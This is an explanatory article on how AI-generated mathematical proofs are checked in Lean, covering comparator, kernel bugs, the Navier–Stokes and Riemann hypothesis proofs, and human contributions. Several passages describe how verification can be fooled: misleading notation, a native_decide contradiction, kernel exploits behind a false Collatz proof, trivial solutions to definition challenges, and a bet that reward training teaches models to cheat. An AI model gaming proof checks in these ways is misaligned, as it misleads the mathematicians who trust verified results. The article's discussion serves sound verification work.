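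GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers that OpenAI dated 4 December. Lean accepted a proof that a certain space has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, the structure that makes calculus possible on it. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but Lean checked only the single counterexample.

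### Does the code compile?

Compiling is routine for a short file but can be difficult for a large AI-generated proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

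Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so compiling a stranger's proof can be as risky as running any other unknown program. Buzzard therefore used a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read or change.

A file can also fail to compile because of the version of Lean rather than an error in the mathematics. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under version 4.36.0, the current one in November, although their theorems were still true. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which version to use.

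A Lean file can compile even when a proof in it is incomplete. Lean lets users write the word `sorry` where a proof is missing, so that they can work on other parts first, and it shows a warning when the file compiles.

### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

An author who cannot prove a step may declare it to be an axiom. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, and any use of `sorry` also appears in the list. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms:

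- `propext`, which treats two statements as equal if each implies the other;
- `Quot.sound`, which allows proofs to treat related objects as equal, as when we regard 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction;
- `Classical.choice`, which selects an element from any collection that has one.

An additional axiom can be legitimate if it stands for a known theorem that nobody has formalised yet. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted this use but thought that each such axiom made a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warned about contradictory assumptions. A theorem that begins "let *n* be less than 3 and greater than 5" can be proved with any conclusion, because no such number exists. Such tricks were rare at the time.

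In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed why the list of axioms matters. It presented a very short file that seemed to prove the theorem and received the blue check marks that Lean's editor uses to mark an accepted proof. One of Lean's text-handling functions gave a different answer in compiled code than its logical definition required. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

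The file used the option `native_decide`, which accepts a compiled program's result on trust and records this as an extra axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. Anyone who ran `#print axioms` would have seen that axiom, and comparator would have rejected the proof if its user had permitted only the three standard axioms. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the most urgent part about three hours after the report and the rest within five days, and the test release 4.34.0-rc1 includes the fixes.

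Printing a theorem's axioms is not enough to detect deliberate deception, because Lean code can change the notation used in later lines. A theorem may then look right to a reader while Lean checks a different statement. Lean's reference manual calls code designed to mislead "malicious" and includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. It recommends checking all such code with a tool called comparator.

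To use comparator, a person first writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file and leaves the proof blank. The AI system supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the main steps:

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, which cannot run as a program.
2. It checks that the theorem, and every definition used in its statement, is identical in both files.
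3. It checks that the proof depends only on the permitted axioms.
4. It sends the exported proof to the kernel and, if the user wishes, to a second kernel as well.

A proof that passes Comparator proves the challenge statement, provided that the sandbox works, at least one of the kernels is correct, and nobody has tampered with the challenge file or the libraries it imports. Comparator cannot detect a mistake in the challenge statement. If a person had written the faulty twin prime statement in the challenge file, the easy proof would pass.

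Some challenges ask the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof, which creates another way to pass without solving the problem. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver fill in an answer *X* and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when *X* does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define *X* as the Riemann hypothesis itself and finish the proof in one trivial step. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

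### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The code contained no `sorry` and passed both the official kernel and an independent kernel, nanoda, but the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug.

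The bug concerned inductive types, definitions that build objects out of simpler ones. For example, a tree may consist of a list of smaller trees. The kernel failed to check part of some nested definitions like this. Lean's elaborator does perform that check, so an ordinary proof would never reach the faulty part of the kernel. The exploit sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, did not have this bug. Kumar's code also used an unrelated bug in nanoda. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

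Kiran Gopinathan isolated the fault on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another fault a few days earlier, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find several more. Release notes from Lean (2026) and two later sets, for versions 4.32.2 and 4.33.1, describe the main problems.

| Release with the fix | Fault | Did other kernels catch it? |
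|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | An error that only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit | Not stated, but comparator was unaffected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The missing check on nested definitions | Up-to-date nanoda did |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | An unreliable test of whether an expression is a statement | Nanoda did not; lean4lean probably did |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Comparisons whose result depended on the order of earlier ones | Nanoda did |
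| 4.33.1, 21 August | Memory corruption, possible on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Nanoda was unaffected |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Errors in old versions of an arithmetic library that Lean uses | Kernels without that library did |

The release notes for Lean 4.33.1 urged everyone using version 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade. Such a bug is serious because it can lead the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. But neither de Moura's post-mortem nor these release notes identify a genuine theorem that was overturned. The false proofs they describe came from people or AI models that were looking for faults, and the Collatz "disproof" never became an accepted result.

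Breitner, one of Lean's developers, attributed the sudden run of bug discoveries to AI models becoming very good at finding them, and noted that other proof assistants had seen a similar increase. The number of reports in 2026 is therefore a poor measure of whether Lean had become less reliable. By early December, he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to.

### Independent and verified kernels

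The main defence against kernel bugs is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. A false proof can then pass every check only if each kernel has a fault that lets it through. The Lean Kernel Arena tests these checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and by December it had 36 of them.

But the kernels are not fully independent. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug with nested definitions as the official kernel, because its code for them was a translation of the official version. This resembles the overlap between AI authors and AI critics, but it is much easier to investigate because anyone can inspect the code.

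A stronger defence is a kernel that has been proved correct. Carneiro's project aims to provide one, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported that the work had already exposed a soundness bug. The part on inductive types was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. De Moura thought completing it would have revealed the Collatz bug.

Breitner did not want to wait, so he first tried to build a checker that would justify each step in a simpler system based on set theory. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too inefficient to use in practice. He then supervised Anthropic's Claude models as they wrote another kernel, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so if set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

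In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced on 15 October that Lean 4.35.0 included four additional kernels, including con-leche. Users can run them all with one command. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so the extra assurance takes little time for a project of that size. The check is also good evidence that the summer's bugs had not let a false theorem into the library.

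The official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's consistency, so that proof still relies on the older program. An error in the compiler could also make con-leche check proofs incorrectly. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method.

Size is a more practical problem, because the longest proofs are the hardest both to read and to recheck. The Fermat proof has 13 million lines, and a project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. De Moura acknowledged that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this large.

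### How reliable is Lean?

Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. He began his assessment of Lean's reliability with its logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction. One remedy was a set of axioms that exclude unsafe sets, and these developed into ZFC, the usual foundation of modern mathematics. Lean uses a form of another remedy, type theory, in which Russell's paradox is a grammatical error.

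Hales found "some reassurance" in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate between ZFC and a dialect of Lean's type theory. The translation works if we add axioms to ZFC for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. A contradiction in one system would then mean a contradiction in the other.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, showed that Lean's logic can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. A mathematician who accepts those axioms therefore has no reason to doubt Lean's logic on this large class of theorems. The result does not cover programming errors, such as the bugs of 2026. De Moura stressed that the Collatz bug was a mistake in the program, not in the underlying theory.

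Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's bugs are connected to its theory. He objected that Lean's kernel has to handle complicated things such as inductive types directly. Isabelle and the related HOL systems derive them from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the derivation cannot make the system inconsistent. He recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, but acknowledged that people had found bugs in Isabelle too.

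As of 30 July, Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Within weeks, Lean's developers reported several faults that nanoda caught, which weakens his point. But these came from a deliberate search, so we still have no example of a second kernel exposing a false theorem that mathematicians had believed.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists. One of them, Max, wins if within a year a flawed AI-generated proof passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

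Max expects this because developers train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. Such training often teaches models to cheat, and a bug in Lean could be easier to find than a proof. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts would notice, because exploits tend to need unusual commands and comparator exports the proof as inert data that people can examine in many ways. Thomas admits saying little about faulty statements in the trusted file. Both think mathematicians should be as suspicious of new formal definitions as of new axioms.

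A different objection applies even if Lean has no bugs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself. Mathematicians similarly rely on authority when they cite a refereed paper they have not read. A Lean proof has the advantage that anyone can repeat the check, although checking the Fermat proof requires a computer that few mathematicians have.

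## Two landmark cases: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

By December 2026, the most famous problems AI systems had helped solve were the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Lean has accepted a proof of each theorem. Mathematicians checking the Navier–Stokes proof could also read a long paper that OpenAI published, but Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as code.

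### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water. For a velocity *u*, a pressure *p*, an outside force *f* and a viscosity *ν*, which measures the fluid's internal friction, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f* and ∇ · *u* = 0.

The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The third describes friction between neighbouring parcels, and the fourth describes the push from differences in pressure. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. The Millennium problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that it need not. For every positive viscosity, some smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, sets a fluid at rest moving so that its top speed grows without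 bound before time 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. This is alternative C in the official statement of the problem, and the paper also proves D, the version for a flow that repeats in space.

The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and define *f* as the left side of the first equation, but that force will normally blow up too. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that narrows as it speeds up. If *τ* is the time remaining before the blow-up, the radius of the vortex's core is roughly *τ*^(1/2), its height *τ*^(1/2 − *h*) and its speed *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The speed becomes infinite as *τ* approaches zero. The energy is roughly the speed squared times the volume, or *τ*^(−1 − 2*h*) × *τ*^(3/2 − *h*) = *τ*^(1/2 − 3*h*), which shrinks to zero.

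In the ring where this core meets the calmer fluid outside, the equations balance only with an infinite force. The proof adds rapid ripples there, which carry momentum and cancel the infinite part of the force. Further corrections make the remaining force smooth, even at the moment of breakdown.

### From the first agents to the Lean proof

OpenAI began work on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's announcement, staff asked some groups of AI agents to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. About 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September,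 about 88 hours after the first launch.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more or less than Astra to run.

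The agents wrote their proof in ordinary mathematical language. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one behind the agents, then took 17 hours to produce a Lean version. OpenAI released the code with a paper of about 165 pages on 8 September and did not claim the prize. Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians were confident in the result from the first day because of the Lean check. Referees would have taken far longer to judge the paper.

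### Two proofs of the same theorem

In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the argument Lean had checked differed in at least two places from the one in the original paper, though readers could easily have assumed they were the same.

They first explained how this can happen. An AI system that formalises a proof starts with the theorem stated in Lean and uses the written proof as a guide. It revises its code until Lean accepts it, but nothing in this process checks whether the accepted proof follows the written one. As an example, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x*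 + 1). A user who checked only that the code compiled might have concluded that the faulty proof was right.

They then compared two estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest matches in its code. Estimate (8.19) concerns an operation that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction. Controlling *m* derivatives of the result requires *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function in the paper and *m* + 5 in the Lean code. The operation uses up one derivative, which leaves a sum over frequencies *k* whose terms shrink like 1/*k*³ in the paper and 1/*k*⁴ in the Lean proof. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite for any power above 2, so the paper's estimate looks sound. The Lean estimate is a weaker version because it requires one more derivative.

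The other, (10.19), belongs to a proof that two flows starting the same way under the same force must be identical. The paper bounds a quantity using only the size of the difference between the flows. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it does not imply the paper's bound. To prove its bound, the paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators.

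These mismatches do not weaken the main theorem, because Lean's check depends only on the formal statement and the formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not say that the written proof contains an error. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, because the Lean certificate does not cover its lemmas. A later author who quotes estimate (8.19), for example, is relying on half a page of prose that Lean has never checked.

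"Mistranslation" may be too strong a word for what Bastounis and colleagues found. OpenAI described its code as formalising the "results" in its papers, which does not imply that the code follows every step, and a person formalising a proof would also take an easier route if one were available. Two estimates are also a small sample of a 165-page paper. The researchers expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's Euler proof, but have made only preliminary checks. They report that ChatGPT's answers matched their findings on both Navier–Stokes estimates after about three minutes on each. This is weak evidence because their prompts stated what they suspected, but anyone can compare the lines of code they quote.

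They also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity in a text can be harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. People can still compare an individual paper with its code, though Bastounis and colleagues found that work delicate and very slow.

### A proof with no paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, *ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. This sum defines the function for numbers *s* above 1, and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers *s* = *a* + *bi*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has *a* = 1/2. The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread, so the hypothesis would give the tightest possible limit on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number.

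Alpöge's release of 20 November 2026 consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, roughly seven times the size of Mathlib. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, put the number of theorems and lemmas at around 819,000. They include the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Alpöge chose not to publish the prose version he had drafted with Claude, which was over 250,000 pages long. His four-page note described the method only in fragments, so others could check only the code.

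### The first two days of checks

Of Buzzard's four questions about Lean code, whether the formal statement is right usually needs the most human judgement. Here people had answered it in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier as part of their work on Mathlib, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the later proof. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is that if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, whereas Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

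According to Torres's summary of a Quanta report, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the first outsider to compile the code, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) contains a timed log of the first day.

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
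| about 18:17 | Recheck every file with Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted, after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted, after about 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the theorems with Mathlib's statements, using con-leche | All five main theorems match |
| about 21:55 | Recheck every file with lean4lean | All accepted, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
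| 22:05 | Check the exported proof with Lean's kernel and run comparator in full | Still running |

Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Without that comparison, a doctored copy of Mathlib could have changed the meaning of "zeta function" unnoticed. The versions of con-leche and its companion con-ron that came with the current release of Lean could not process one definition in the proof and returned no verdict, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche.

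He ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The kernels, rather than Claude, determined whether the proof passed, which matters because Claude had helped to produce it. He also published the exported proof so that others could repeat the runs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, starting from Alpöge's original files. Rubinstein (2026) recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that by 21 November the code had compiled there too, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted it.

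At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, and comparator and con-leche had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's exactly. The statement listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier wrote that the official kernel's runs on the full export still had no verdict on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard was waiting for comparator to finish. The two accounts may refer to different runs.

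Little doubt remained despite the unfinished runs, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export. Having several kernels was still useful because, as Maier noted, parts of the code skip Lean's usual front-end checks and leave the kernel as the only safeguard. The false Collatz proof of July had reached a kernel bug in a similar way.

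### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The proof was certainly correct, but it was far too long to study. Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reported that they could remove only about 8% and that the shortened version never compiled. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the code, but most of the rest builds tools it needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked.

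Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, 0.4% of the original length. A second edition of about 300,000 lines includes explanations for human readers. Both prove the same five theorems. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The compact edition takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already installed, so far more mathematicians can repeat the check. On 26 November, Rubinstein reported that comparator had finished a full run on the compact edition and that all six of its kernels had accepted the proof.

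Jay scaled down the 250,000 pages of Alpöge's prose draft and estimated that 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate is probably too low, because the compact edition packs more mathematics into each line. But specialists sometimes read proofs of more than a thousand pages, and no group could read 250,000.

### What people know about how the proof works

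An online guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. **A bound on primes.** Add up certain weights over the primes and their powers as far as *x*, and subtract the expected total. For suitable combinations of such sums, the remainder never rises above roughly *x*^(1/2) anywhere in certain ranges of *x*, and these ranges occur arbitrarily far along the number line.
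2. **From primes to zeros.** A zero with real part *b* above 1/2 would make the remainder swing up and down by about *x*ᵇ. In a late enough range, an upward swing would break the bound, so there is no such zero.
3. **Reflection.** A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each nontrivial zero that has real part *a* with one that has real part 1 − *a*. A zero to the left of 1/2 would have a partner to the right of it, and there are none there.

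Number theorists already knew how to carry out the last two parts. Volunteers have also checked these separately in Lean, assuming the bound on primes. Almost all the difficulty, and presumably almost all the code, is in proving that bound.

The bound originates in a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about curves. The method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point. For example, (*x* − 1)³ vanishes three times at *x* = 1. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Maier explains that the new proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes. Alpöge credited Claude with this idea.

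By early December, attempts to write the proof for human readers had not explained why the bound is true. Rubinstein's draft guide, which reached 265 pages on 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a much shorter derivation on 2 December, but it also assumes the crucial arithmetic estimate. Both accounts clarify what Lean has verified.

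These accounts also bring back the risk of a mismatch between the prose and the code. Torres pointed out that Alpöge's release avoided this risk because it had no written proof that could differ from the code. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a translation from Lean into prose can be as unfaithful as one in the other direction. Mathematicians will have to check each readable version themselves, even though they know its conclusion is true.

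### Results that people have digested and results they have not

De Toffoli and Duede wrote *After Math* (2026) in response to the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. A chess game is over when one side wins, but mathematicians also want to learn something from a proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three results that appeared on 20 November by how "digested" they were, beginning with the most digested:

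1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy use of AI, that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. They wrote a proof that people can read and formalised it in Lean.
2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. The general strategy is clear: compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The paper needs more work before it is a proper professional proof.
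3. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

Tao did not include OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, which uses an outside force. It would probably rank near the second result, because its paper has a physical description of the vortex and an 18-page outline of the proof. A more polished paper might not rank much higher, since readers would still have to check each step themselves.

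On 22 November, according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from beginning to end. Tao thought the proof would take some time to digest but saw an advantage in having a human author to ask. Persiflage, who tells students that understanding is the goal, looked forward to learning more about the proof as mathematicians worked it out together.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the theorem. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these depend only on its being true. One consequence is Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. Somebody had already formalised the proof that this inequality follows from the hypothesis. Volunteers joined that code to Alpöge's, and comparator accepted the combined proof within two days of the release. Nobody had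 to understand the theta lifts to do this. But a mathematician who wants to extend the method to other *L*-functions needs to know why the bound holds.

Few people were waiting for the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem in this way. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that a solution would not radically change weather forecasting or other applications, because engineers and scientists already know from experience what their simulations can do. He valued the problem more as a source of new techniques, and feared that a largely AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. The written proof in OpenAI's paper does describe techniques that others could learn from, including the ripples that cancel an infinite force, but it still needs a human referee.

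## How much humans contribute when AI finds the proof

People played different parts in the two landmark proofs. Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for weeks and steered it towards a method. OpenAI's staff gave the Navier–Stokes problem to thousands of agents and intervened mainly to move agents between problems and to pass on an earlier solution. A proof that depended on a leading specialist's hints is weak evidence of what the same system would do for someone without that knowledge.

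### A scale with two axes

In early 2026 Feng and colleagues suggested rating AI-generated mathematics separately for the AI's share of the work and the significance of the result. A trivial result that an AI produced without human help would rate high for autonomy and low for significance. They modeled the proposal on the autonomy levels that the engineering association SAE defines for self-driving cars. Only a few experts can judge whether a typical new theorem is original and important, and Feng and colleagues thought this had let misinformation about AI results spread in the popular media.

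They placed their own results as follows.

| Significance | Primarily human, with secondary AI input | Human–AI collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1. Minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2. Publishable research | Two papers to which Aletheia contributed intermediate results | Generalisation of problem 1051; bounds for interacting particles | Eigenweights |
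| 3. Major advance | | | |
| 4. Landmark breakthrough | | | |

Aletheia calculated the eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry, without human intervention, but people did a good deal before the run began. Feng and two co-authors needed the constants for a theorem but could work out only some of them. One family, whose answer they knew, became a test problem for Google DeepMind's models. When a model eventually solved it, the three preferred its solution to their own and replaced the proofs in their paper. The team asked Aletheia for the general formula only after this, and it found the formula using algebraic combinatorics, a field the three did not know well. Aletheia supplied all the mathematics, in response to a question that the mathematicians posed and already had reason to think a model could answer.

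"Essentially autonomous" therefore describes the search for a proof better than it describes the whole project. It is more informative to ask separately who chose the problem, steered the search, found errors, checked the result and wrote it up. Five cases from autumn 2026 range roughly from the most guided to the least.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge chose this problem long before he could have had an AI collaborator. In a passage of his note quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), he recalled secretly planning as a student to work on it decades later, and trying to learn every tool it might need. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further passages, in which Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to a realistic setting where they might also work together.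 Claude then "far outpaced" him. He described tens of surprises from Claude, including its suggestion for the length of the chain of theta lifts.

Lean detected errors as the two formalised the argument, and outsiders repeated the check. Nobody has yet written a complete proof that people can follow.

Accounts differ on how long the work took. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) describes a collaboration over months, but Mowshowitz reports that the timeline in the note runs from 6 October to 16 November, or 41 days. Alpöge also mentions months of broader work with Claude, which may explain the difference. The timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement about a Stepanov determinant, on the day of the company's October release, so Alpöge and Claude probably also built on a result from another company's AI.

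Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, believes that current systems could not have proved the hypothesis without Alpöge. Quanta Magazine wrote more cautiously that the result "seems to have required" his expertise. The note supports this view, since Alpöge chose the setting in which the method worked. But it also describes Claude leading the final stage, so a later model might need less direction.

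Alpöge had needed to do less in July, when he used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. A colleague suggested the problem, Claude found a counterexample, and independent mathematicians confirmed it (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian Magazine). Checking such a counterexample means computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

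### Carlo Pagano and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we allow numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A system's class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups across many such systems.

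In December 2026 Google DeepMind's agents proved one case, for the imaginary quadratic fields, which are built from square roots of negative numbers. They showed that the 5-torsion subgroup of the class group, which consists of the elements whose fifth power is the identity, has an average size of exactly 2 across these fields. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971. For 5, they had not even been able to show that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

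Carlo Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, was the only human collaborator on the company's claimed proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture. He guided two systems of agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, running on an internal version of Gemini 4. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, credits Cogentic with the arguments. Cogentic also wrote the Lean proofs of the main theorems. Google DeepMind ran the Lean check itself and had not released the code when it posted the two papers (Radar Digital, *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026).

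"Guided" could describe different levels of human contribution. If Pagano proposed the setting or the method, as Alpöge did, the result is a clear collaboration. If he mostly set the problem and asked the AI to fill gaps, the work is closer to an autonomous run.

Cogentic has also worked without a mathematician. On 25 November, Google posted six Cogentic papers, totaling 274 pages. 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that, according to the project's description, Cogentic produced them from the problem statements alone. One presents a whole-number factoring method whose speed no longer depends on unproved assumptions. Another presents a method for finding approximate equilibria in two-player games with an error of 1/5, while the best comparable methods had errors above 1/3. Cogentic can evidently produce long research papers on its own, but these problems differed from those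 in December, so we cannot tell what Pagano's guidance added then.

### People who came in after the discovery

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight (for example, length). On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

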